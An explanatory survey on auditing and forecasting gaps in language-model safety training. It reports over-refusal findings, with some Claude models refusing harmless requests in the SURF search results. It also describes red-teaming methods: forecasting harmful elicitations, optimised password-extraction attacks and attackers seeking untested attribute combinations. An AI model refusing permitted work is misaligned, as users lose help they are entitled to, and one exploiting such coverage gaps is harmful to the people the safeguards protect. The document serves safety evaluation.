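If a failure is too rare to appear in the tests, a developer can try to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a harmful response, even if the model refused when they tried it. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

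For each prompt with elicitation probability q, they calculate the score

ψ = −log(−log q)

which rises as q rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. On the line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log q by 0.75.

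| Number of prompts | Forecast for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 |

#### Accuracy and assumptions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

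The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easy to compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that sampled full responses.

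The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that the line continues beyond the test data, and that the highest test scores represent the most dangerous prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not test the method when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

Estimating the elicitation probabilities can also take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and correcting for the change. With 500 samples, it can estimate a harmful-response probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response about 95% of the time. This helps with rare responses to a known prompt but doesn't generate prompts missing from the test.

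#### Missing kinds of prompts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when a test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that the researchers had optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line used for the forecast reflected only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast was too low.

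The forecast has three main sources of error. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes it too high, which fits the earlier study, where only 34% of forecasts were too low. A curved tail can push the forecast in either direction. A dangerous kind of prompt that appears only in deployment makes it too low.

The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

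They then trained models to make the forecasts more accurate. At each step, they divided the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set and used the forecast error as the training loss. In the password experiment, the training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the highest probability of a leak. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needed scores from deployment-sized sets, and the new test sets contained only kinds of task seen in training.

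## What can be guaranteed for a combination that is absent from the data?

If a combination never occurs in the data, its frequency p is 0 and the bound e/p puts no limit on its violation rate. Any guarantee then requires an assumption about how the model's behaviour on the missing combination relates to its behaviour on the others. Researchers have proved useful results under several such assumptions, but it is hard to show that any of them holds for a safety constraint.

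### Without an assumption, nothing follows

As in the worked example, let s(a, b) be a model's bad-behaviour score on harmful requests, with a = 1 if the conversation is not in English and b = 1 if the model has tools. Now imagine a second model with the score

s(a, b) + c·ab

The two models have the same scores on (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). They differ by c on (1,1), and c can be any number.

A weak assumption may not help much. *Engression* (2023), which studies prediction outside the observed range, shows that two functions can agree on every observed input and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount elsewhere, even if both never decrease. In the example, a developer might assume that tools and a foreign language can each only make behaviour worse. This implies that s(1,1) is at least as large as s(1,0) and s(0,1), but it sets no upper limit on the bad behaviour.

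### What additivity buys

Suppose instead that the attributes contribute separately, so that s(a, b) is one number for the language plus another for the tools. Switching from English to Turkish then changes the score by the same amount with and without tools, so

s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1) − s(0,0)

If the observed scores are 1 for (0,0), 2 for (1,0) and 2.5 for (0,1), the missing score for (1,1) is 2 + 2.5 − 1 = 3.5. If training drives all three observed scores to 0, the score for (1,1) is also 0, even though the data contains no example of it. If each observed score is within 0.01 of 0, the score for (1,1) is within 0.03 of 0.

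This result fails if the score also contains an interaction term, w·ab. The formula is then wrong by exactly w, which is why the worked example ended with three scores at 0 and the fourth at 3. We can't detect this error from the observed scores, because an additive rule can fit any three numbers exactly.

Additivity also depends on the scale. Suppose a model's violation rate is 1% in English without tools, 5% in Turkish without tools and 10% in English with tools.

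| Quantity that adds up | Predicted rate in Turkish with tools |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | 14% |
| Log-odds of a violation | 37% |
| Logarithm of the violation rate | 50% |

All three assumptions fit the observed rates perfectly, so the data can't show which prediction is right.

*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) makes a similar point about experiments that measure the effects of interventions. Under the paper's other assumptions, the data are enough to identify the shifts that the observed interventions cause, whether or not those shifts are additive. Additivity makes it possible to predict the effect of a new intervention from the observed ones.

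### Which missing combinations the data determine

Mahajan and colleagues extend this arithmetic to any number of attributes and values. They apply it to the probability of an input, such as a picture x in the Waterbirds dataset, given its attributes:

p(x | bird, background) = exp(−E₁(x, bird) − E₂(x, background)) / Z(bird, background)

E₁ is an energy, a number that is low when the picture fits the type of bird. E₂ does the same for the background, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each energy can be as complicated as necessary, but none may depend on both the bird and the background. The logarithm of p is then additive, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the picture, and three groups determine the fourth:

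waterbird on land = waterbird on water + landbird on land − landbird on water

The weights in this sum are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. The discrete affine hull of the observed combinations is the set of all combinations that can be written as a weighted sum of observed ones with weights that add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if a model with additive energies matches the true probabilities on the observed combinations, it also matches them everywhere in the hull. The same hull applies to any additive score, including s.

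With two attributes, one can find the hull on a grid by filling in the fourth corner of every rectangle that has three known corners, and repeating until nothing changes. In this example, the data include every language and every tool setting:

| | Chat only | Browser | Email | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | observed | observed | unknown | unknown |
| French | observed | determined | unknown | unknown |
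| Turkish | unknown | unknown | observed | observed |
| Thai | unknown | unknown | observed | determined |

The observed cells form two blocks that share no language and no tool setting. Adding 5 to the contributions of English and French and subtracting 5 from those of chat and browser changes no score inside either block, but it raises the score for English with email by 5. The data therefore can't determine that cell's score, and Mahajan and colleagues prove that the same problem arises outside any hull of this kind. Observing English with email would join the blocks and determine the whole table.

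If two attributes have d values each, 2d − 1 well-chosen combinations are enough to determine all d², which is 7 of the 16 here. For m attributes with d values each, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) randomly chosen combinations determine all dᵐ with probability at least 1 − 1/c. With ten attributes of ten values each, about 5,300 random combinations determine all 10 billion with probability at least 95%. Four of the eight combinations of harm, tools and language are enough to determine the rest: harmful and harmless English requests without tools, harmful English requests with tools, and harmful Turkish requests without tools.

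The saving shrinks quickly once attributes interact. If pairs of attributes can interact but all three together cannot, the developer needs seven of the eight combinations to determine the last:

s(1,1,1) = s(1,1,0) + s(1,0,1) + s(0,1,1) − s(1,0,0) − s(0,1,0) − s(0,0,1) + s(0,0,0)

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a more general condition for inputs shaped by hidden factors. The guarantee extends to an unseen combination if, for every factor, some observed combination covers the values that the factor's causes can take.

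#### Leaving out one group at a time

Mahajan and colleagues turn the theorem into a training method, compositional risk minimization. It trains a classifier with additive energies to predict the bird and the background together. An ordinary classifier would learn that the missing group has zero probability, so the method then replaces the training frequencies with equal ones and calculates a new offset for every group, including the missing one.

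To test it, they removed one group at a time from the training and validation data but kept every group in the test data. A sixth dataset, NICO++, already lacked some groups. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on its worst group, averaged over the choices of missing group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | Compositional risk minimization | The same, with no group removed |
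|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 60.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| NICO++ (objects) | 35.3% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 39.0% |

The method scored highest on every dataset, though its lead on Waterbirds and NICO++ was within the noise. On the other datasets, it beat the best alternative by 2 to 14 points. Removing the new offsets sharply lowered its score on Waterbirds, to 55.7%.

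Removing a group still lowered the method's score by up to 16 points, with the largest drop on MultiNLI. The theorem assumes unlimited data, exactly additive energies, and groups that look the same in training and in use. Real datasets meet these conditions only approximately. The theorem is also only about recognising attributes. A developer could use such a classifier to recognise harmful requests in a new setting, but the classifier would not control how the language model responds to them.

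### What kernel models can express

Lippl and Stachenfeld ask what a model can do with an unseen combination when additivity isn't built into the model. They study kernel models, which learn a weighted sum of fixed features and can approximate neural networks whose internal features change little during training. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

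Such a model can fit any training data. On a new input, however, its output is always a sum of values for the single components and for the groups of components that occurred together in training. Suppose the data contain harmful Turkish requests and harmful requests with tools, but never Turkish with tools. For a harmful Turkish request with tools, the output is

f(harmful) + f(Turkish) + f(tools) + f(harmful, Turkish) + f(harmful, tools)

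plus a constant. It has no term for Turkish with tools or for all three together. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. It is less restrictive than plain additivity, because the model can reuse any interaction that it has already met.

Some tasks are still impossible. Suppose A and C belong to one class, D and F belong to another, and the model must determine whether two items belong to the same class. Its output should be high for (A, C) and (D, F) and low for (A, F) and (D, C). If none of these four pairs occurred in training, the output for each is f₁ of the first item plus f₂ of the second. The first two outputs then have the same total as the last two, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F), so no choice of values can make the first two high and the last two low.

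#### Failures on tasks the model could solve

Even if the right rule is additive, training may not find it. In one task, each of two components has a hidden value and the model must add the values. The training data contain every pair in which at least one component comes from a chosen set of p values. If the average value is zero both in this set and overall, the model's answer on unseen pairs is the true sum multiplied by

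m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the model's features represent each single component, and 1 − 2S measures how strongly they represent the specific pair. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model outputs 4 when the true sum is 6. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89.

Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which spreads the answer over all the available features, including those for specific training pairs. A new pair doesn't activate these pair-specific features, so part of the answer is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. A safety correction could weaken in the same way on an unseen combination, even if the penalty on the training data had reached zero.

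Shortcut bias can cause more errors in a second task, where a context determines which of two features gives the right category. The hardest version leaves out every case in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. The context alone predicts the right answer in two-thirds of the remaining cases but in none of the missing ones. Kernel models got either all of the missing cases right or none of them, depending on how strongly they represented the different conjunctions.

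Deep image networks behaved similarly. Their sums on unseen pairs were too small, though larger training sets usually reduced the error. The networks also did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. The theory doesn't give quantitative bounds for such networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models. They also note that networks that learn differently might escape these limits.

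### Penalties for the same predictor in every environment

A developer could instead try to train a model to ignore attributes that should not matter. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass differs between the countries, but the link between cows and their shape stays the same. A predictor that is optimal in both countries should therefore rely on shape.

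They call each such set of data an environment, and look for a representation Φ on which a single classifier w is optimal in all of them:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), where w minimises R^e(·∘Φ) in every training environment e

R^e is the average loss in environment e. This problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice they minimise

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

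The second term, the penalty, multiplies the predictor's output by a number w and measures how quickly the loss would change if w moved away from 1. If rescaling the output would reduce the loss in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there and the penalty is positive.

Like other penalties averaged over data, this one has no term for an environment absent from the data. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments extends to all environments their model allows. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

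#### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that the linear condition is demanding. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for d_e environmental features. Even with unlimited data from each environment, the objective yields the best invariant predictor only if there are more than d_e training environments. If there are d_e or fewer, and they differ in the usual way, a predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

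A feature can look invariant in every training environment and still fail in a new one. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and two environmental features have the same amount of noise in every environment. Their averages are (y, 0) in one training environment and (0, y) in the other. Their sum averages y in both, so it looks invariant and helps prediction. In a new environment where the averages are (−y, −y), the sum averages −2y and predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of (y, y) would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because it would average 2y there.

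In safety training, the environmental features might include language, topic, wording, software and conversation length. A developer is unlikely to have more environments than features.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the best invariant one close to the training environments and switches to an ordinary predictor elsewhere. The switch affects at most a share

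exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

of the training data, where ε > 1 sets the size of the region around each environment. With 1,000 environmental features and ε = 1.5, that is about 3 in 10¹⁴, so the penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor relies on environmental features for nearly every input. If their relation to the label is reversed strongly enough there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

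This proves that a predictor can have a low penalty and still fail, but not that gradient descent would find such a predictor. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of the penalty can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. When Mahajan and colleagues removed groups, invariant risk minimization did worse than ordinary training on four of the six datasets, including Waterbirds (28.7% against 43.0%).

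Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, adapt the idea to training one model on another's reasoning. They replace the constraint on environments with a mask on individual entries of the gradient, and they acknowledge the conditions under which the original method fails.

### Does safety have the required structure?

Many harms arise from an interaction. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a test set about daily life, includes the danger of mixing disinfectant with toilet cleaner. If using either product alone has a harm score of 0, and so does using neither, additivity predicts 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for using both and misses the entire harm. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) builds its unsafe pairs of images and texts on the same principle, that harm can come from the combination.

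Interactions can also remove harm. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) uses 428 pairs from the same benchmark in which the image or the text may look unsafe alone but the two together are harmless, for example because the scene is fictional. A developer therefore can't assume an additive prediction always errs in the same direction. The researchers chose these cases because the parts interact, so the test sets don't show how common such interactions are in ordinary use.

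However, the desired response can be simple even when the harm is complex. A model should refuse a forged prescription in any language, with or without tools, so the right answer depends on only one attribute. The same is true of the cleaning products if an early layer of the model combines them into a single feature for "dangerous". The later layers then only need to respond to that feature, and the remaining problem on a new combination is recognising harm.

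Research on images partly supports this hope. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise two attributes at once, such as shape and colour. Performance on unseen combinations improved when the training data had a greater variety of values and combinations, but not when it only had more images of the same combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh also prove that if a network represents each image as a sum of one vector per attribute, seeing two combinations for each value is enough for it to generalise to all the rest.

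Uselis, Dittadi and Oh's later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), suggests that this structure is necessary as well as useful. It considers linear classifiers that recognise every attribute in every combination and give the same probabilities whichever valid training set they learn from. For yes-or-no attributes and standard training, such classifiers can exist only if the representation is additive and the directions for different attributes are orthogonal. Widely used image models have this structure only in part, and those with more of it generalise better to unseen combinations.

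These attributes are much easier to define than harm, and they are directly visible in images. So the results don't show that a language model represents harm as one general concept, or that such a concept would activate in an unfamiliar setting.

A model might also recognise a new interaction because it resembles a known one. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studies learners that swap one part for another if the two have had the same effect wherever the data allow a comparison. If two disinfectants behave alike with every substance that both were mixed with, and the data show that one is dangerous with toilet cleaner, such a learner can infer that the other is too. It can't infer anything about a mixture that no chain of swaps connects to an observed one.

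A model that has learned skills separately may not be able to combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) finds that a new prompt can require familiar skills in combinations that training never covered. When the researchers withheld a skill and then tried to restore it, examples of the skill alone were not enough for the deeper tasks, and the model needed examples that combined it with other skills. A model that recognises harm in English and understands Turkish might similarly need some examples of harm in Turkish.

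Reducing the problem to recognition therefore still requires a guarantee that the model recognises harm in the new setting and that nothing in the setting stops it from refusing. If the model missed at most 1% of harmful requests and failed to refuse at most 2% of those it recognised, its violation rate would be at most 3%. Both limits would have to hold for the missing combination, but the data contain no examples of it from which to estimate either rate.

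## How can the missing coverage be audited?

A developer has to know which combinations are missing before testing them or collecting examples of them. An audit begins with a list of attributes that might affect the model's behaviour. For each constraint, the developer labels the data it acted on with these attributes, counts how often each combination appears, compares the counts with expected use, and tests the model on the missing combinations. The methods for these steps come from software testing, statistics and recent research on language models.

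### Attributes and labels

Counting combinations can reveal gaps only among the attributes a developer lists. Access to tools is an obvious candidate, and so is language, because a model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another, as *ASTRAL* (2025) notes. That paper describes a program that writes safety tests for language models, and it uses three other attributes: harm category, writing style (such as slang or technical terms) and persuasion technique. It also cites evidence that safety tests are unbalanced even on single attributes, with fewer prompts about political beliefs than about sexually explicit content.

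The developer should count examples separately for each constraint, because refusal examples, the prompts for a KL penalty and the comparisons behind a reward model may cover different situations. For a gated penalty, the count should include only the examples on which the gate was open. A dataset might contain thousands of Turkish conversations with tools, but if all of them are harmless, a penalty on answering harmful requests has never acted on that combination. The training software can record the gate's value for every example, which is more reliable than adding labels later.

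Most datasets are too large for people to label by hand. A classifier can do it, but its mistakes matter most for rare combinations. Suppose 100 of a million examples contain a combination, and the classifier finds all of them but also wrongly reports it in 1% of the others. It will report about 10,100 cases, 99% of them wrong. If the true number were zero, it would still report 10,000, and the combination would look well covered. Someone should therefore read a sample of the reported examples for any count that matters.

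### Counting combinations

Combinatorial testing is a branch of software testing that checks how inputs interact without trying every possible input. Its basic measure is t-way coverage, the share of the possible settings of every t attributes taken together that appear in a dataset:

CC_t(D) = |D^t| / |U^t|

Here D^t is the set of t-way settings in the dataset D, U^t is the set of all valid t-way settings, and bars denote the size of a set. With n attributes of v values each, there are C(n, t) · v^t possible t-way settings, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes from n. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have 760 pair settings (190 pairs with four settings each) and 9,120 triple settings (1,140 triples with eight settings each). They have more than a million full combinations, so covering all pairs or triples is much more realistic than covering every full combination.

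The table applies the measure to the earlier example with three attributes: harm, tools and language. Both datasets contain harmful and harmless requests.

| Safety dataset | Single values covered | Pair settings covered | Triple settings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chats without tools | 4 of 6 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus English with tools and Turkish without tools | 6 of 6 | 11 of 12 | 6 of 8 |

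The larger dataset covers every value and 92% of the pair settings. The one missing pair setting, Turkish with tools, is also why two triples are missing.

An overall coverage figure can hide a badly covered pair, so the lowest coverage of any pair is also worth reporting. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example with four yes-or-no components, where the tests cover 19 of the 24 pair settings (79%) but only two of the four settings of one pair. The paper also cites an analysis of tests that engineers wrote by hand for the train maker Bombardier. Those tests covered 78.6% of pair settings on average, 57% of triple settings and 13% of six-way settings.

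Testers mostly use small values of t because most software faults involve few inputs. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), studies of fault reports found that testing every pair of settings could detect over 70% of faults, every triple about 90%, and every six-way combination nearly all. These figures come from conventional software, and language models' failures may not follow the same pattern. Testing also quickly becomes impractical as t grows. *STELLAR* (2026), another program for testing language models, has so many test features that its developers considered full coverage infeasible and used four-way coverage as a comparison.

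The analyst also has to decide which combinations are valid. In one example from Kuhn and colleagues, a vehicle simulation includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather in sunshine, but not snow in sunshine. If the analyst assumes that the data already contain every relevant combination, measured coverage is 100% and the results don't show that snow in sunshine is missing.

### Comparing the data with expected use

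Many of the possible combinations may never arise. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore defined a measure that compares two datasets directly. Its later form, set-difference coverage, is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other:

SDCC_t(use, training) = |use^t \ training^t| / |use^t|

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". The value is 0 if every combination in the first dataset appears in the second, and 1 if none does (*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*).

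The set difference depends on the order of the two datasets. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that learned to detect aircraft in about 22,000 pictures from southern California and performed significantly worse on about 10,000 pictures from northern California. The southern pictures contained 88% of the combinations in the northern ones, a set difference of 0.12, while the northern pictures contained 98% of those in the southern ones, a set difference of 0.02. SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, which summarises a 2024 article, reports that a model trained on the larger dataset lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller dataset did not lose accuracy on the larger one. One could have predicted this from the set difference, but would have predicted the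 opposite from the number of pictures. A single pair of datasets is weak evidence that the measure can be used to predict failures in general.

#### Why one example is not enough

Eight well-chosen examples can cover all 760 pair settings of twenty yes-or-no attributes. That could be a good result for testing conventional software. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many software faults are deterministic, so a test set has to contain the faulty combination only once. But a machine-learning model learns through repetition, and one example of a combination may not influence it enough.

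Lanus and colleagues measured how often each combination appeared in a training set, and how uneven frequencies affected several classical machine-learning algorithms. Performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the data became more uneven. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always help. This was a pilot study on one dataset, but it suggests a developer can't infer a model's behaviour from the counts alone.

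An audit should at least put the counts beside the expected use. The table shows an invented safety dataset of 100,000 harmful requests.

| Harmful requests | Examples in the safety data | Share of the safety data | Share of expected harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no tools | 90,000 | 90% | 60% |
| Turkish, no tools | 9,990 | 9.99% | 20% |
| English, tools | 10 | 0.01% | 15% |
| Turkish, tools | 0 | 0% | 5% |

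One of the four combinations, Turkish requests with tools, is missing, so the set difference is 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if that combination made up half of expected use. Weighting by expected use gives a gap of 5%. Including English requests with tools, which have only ten examples, raises the gap to 20%.

#### Two applications from 2026

In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,170 tasks for training AI agents in computing and mathematics. They labelled each task on 19 attributes, including the tools it needs and the kind of error the agent must repair. They required pairwise coverage, meaning that every valid pair of attribute values had to appear in at least one task. To fill the gaps, they repeatedly chose the new task that added the most missing pairs.

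The requirement prevents what Hu and colleagues call template locking, in which a dataset is balanced on every attribute but the values appear in only a few fixed combinations. They measure coverage only after removing tasks that fail their quality checks, so a broken task can't count toward it. Their aim was to improve the agents' abilities rather than their safety. The requirement accepts a single example of a pair, which may be too few for a penalty to have much effect.

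*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether data follow the distribution expected in use. For a system that warns pilots of collisions, the simulated values of relative altitude spanned 93% of the intended range and fell into 90% of its intervals. But most of the values were close together, and their KL divergence from the expected distribution was 1.04, which is a failure under the researchers' guidelines because it is at least 0.5.

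The same calculation on the table of harmful requests gives 1.53, using their rule that an empty category counts as one in a million. The largest contribution, 1.10, comes from English requests with tools. The contribution from each category is more useful than the total because it shows where to collect data.

The result depends on the expected distribution. Stefani and colleagues recommend basing it on real-world data if possible, and otherwise on reference simulations, physical assumptions or expert judgement, in that order. They acknowledge that their altitude data failed partly because they had assumed a very broad distribution. They check each attribute separately and leave combinations to a companion method, because the European aviation regulator also expects evidence of pairwise coverage. For a language model, the expected distribution should include attacks as well as ordinary requests.

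### Estimating what has not appeared yet

A record of past use will itself lack some of the combinations that users go on to produce. The Good-Turing estimate gives the total probability of these unseen combinations, without identifying any of them. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ combinations appear exactly once among N examples, then

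probability that the next example has an unseen combination ≈ N₁/N

Suppose a million conversations include 4,000 whose combination appears only once. Then about 4,000/1,000,000, or 0.4%, of new conversations from the same source will have a combination absent from the original million. That is about 40,000 of the next ten million conversations.

This works because exactly 4,000 of the million conversations have a combination that appears in none of the other 999,999. If the conversations arrived in random order, the chance that the last one was among these 4,000, and so brought a new combination, was 0.4%. The next conversation from the same source has almost the same chance of bringing one.

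The estimate depends on the number of attributes. It can be close to zero with only two or three, because every combination may appear many times, and close to 100% with thirty or more, because nearly every conversation may be unique. A developer may therefore need to shorten the list. Badorf, Durso and Walker (2026) did this in another machine-learning setting by looking for combinations that were common in one group of examples and rare in another. Their method performed about as well as principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce the number of features, and was easier to explain.

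Copies can also distort the estimate. If a developer adds one reworded copy of every prompt, each combination appears at least twice, so N₁ falls to zero even though the data cover no new combinations. The developer should count each family of related prompts once.

The estimate fails when the source of the conversations changes, because the next conversation no longer resembles a random draw from the old ones. Suppose the million conversations came from a chat product without tools. The company then releases a version with tools, and 5% of the new conversations are Turkish requests that use them. At least 5% of the new conversations then have an unseen combination, which is more than 12 times the estimate, and nothing in the old data indicated this. An attacker who looks for untested combinations also violates the assumption of random draws. Safety datasets are a poor basis for the estimate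 too, because developers usually select or write the examples instead of drawing them at random from use.

### Counting co-activations

A hand-chosen list of attributes leaves out anything its compilers did not think of. One alternative is to take the attributes from the model's internal activity, as *RACC* (2026) does for safety tests. It uses a set of harmful prompts to find patterns in that activity related to chosen kinds of harm, then measures how well a test set covers those patterns.

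A developer could audit training data in a similar way with a sparse autoencoder, by counting how often each pair of its features is active in the same example. If feature i is active in a share p_i of N examples and feature j in a share p_j, and the two are unrelated, they should be active together in about

N · p_i · p_j

examples. With a million examples and shares of 1% and 2%, the expected count is 200. An actual count of zero would be strong evidence that the way the developer collected the data excludes the combination. If both shares are 0.01%, the expected count is 0.01, so a count of zero means very little.

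An autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of features. The developer could reduce this to about 818,000 by counting only pairs that include at least one of, say, 50 features related to harm. The unit counted should also match the constraint. If a penalty compares two features on each token, the developer should count the tokens on which both are active. For refusal training, it is more suitable to count whole prompts, because different words may reveal the harm and the language.

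These counts are only as reliable as the features. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether features stay active when a description becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the features for "shovel" active. The researchers built 200 sequences in which a noun gained up to five compatible adjectives, and recorded which features remained active on the noun itself. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly the same in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

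If a feature for harmful requests switches off whenever the model has tools, a co-activation count will show no harmful requests with tools, even if the dataset contains thousands. The developer might then collect data that they already have. A more dangerous error is that the audit will miss a real gap, because the feature will also stay off in the records of real use and the combination will seem not to arise there. If the penalty is gated on that same feature, however, the count of zero is correct for the penalty's coverage, because the gate never opened on those requests.

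Counting over several layers might recover some of the lost features. Bolik and colleagues found that in a small Gemma model, about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer. They studied adjectives and nouns, so the rate for harmful requests and tools could be very different. Before relying on a feature, a developer can check whether it stays active in hand-labelled examples of the combination.

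### Searching for failures with SURF

Developers can also search for failures directly, because a list of gaps can be too long to test in full and a covered combination can still fail. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program for this called SURF. The paper is about post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for these stages from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If one chunk has a distinctive style, the model may learn to respond to the style. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

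SURF needs only the ability to send prompts to a model and read its answers:

1. The auditor writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is out of place, such as refusing a harmless request.
2. The program draws up to five attributes for each prompt from a long list, which might include "The query is in Russian". A language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round usually has 360 prompts.
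3. The model under test answers each prompt, and another model scores the answers from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and uses them to calculate a new weight for each attribute.
5. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights.

The weight of attribute a is

w(a) = Σ_j s_j · 1[a ∈ A_j]

where s_j is the score of kept prompt j, A_j is its set of attributes, and the last factor is 1 if a is in that set and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program has kept three prompts: one about code in Turkish with a score of 90, a formal one in Turkish with a score of 80, and one about code in a poem with a score of 40. "Turkish" has a weight of 170, "code" 130, "formal" 80 and "poem" 40. The program will then choose "Turkish" in about 40% of draws and "poem" in about 10%.

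A typical search has 20 rounds. Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches in parallel because each tended to settle on a different group of attributes.

SURF weights attributes individually, so it doesn't begin to favor a dangerous pair until it draws both attributes by chance in the same prompt. With a list of 1,000 equally likely attributes and five per prompt, a particular pair appears in about one prompt in 50,000. The first round of 15 searches has 5,400 prompts, so it has about a 10% chance of including that pair. SURF is therefore better at finding failures that have many triggers than at proving that a particular combination is safe.

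Murray and colleagues searched for five behaviours in models released by late 2025. The table shows what percentage of the 75 final results for each model and behaviour broke the rubric.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
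| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
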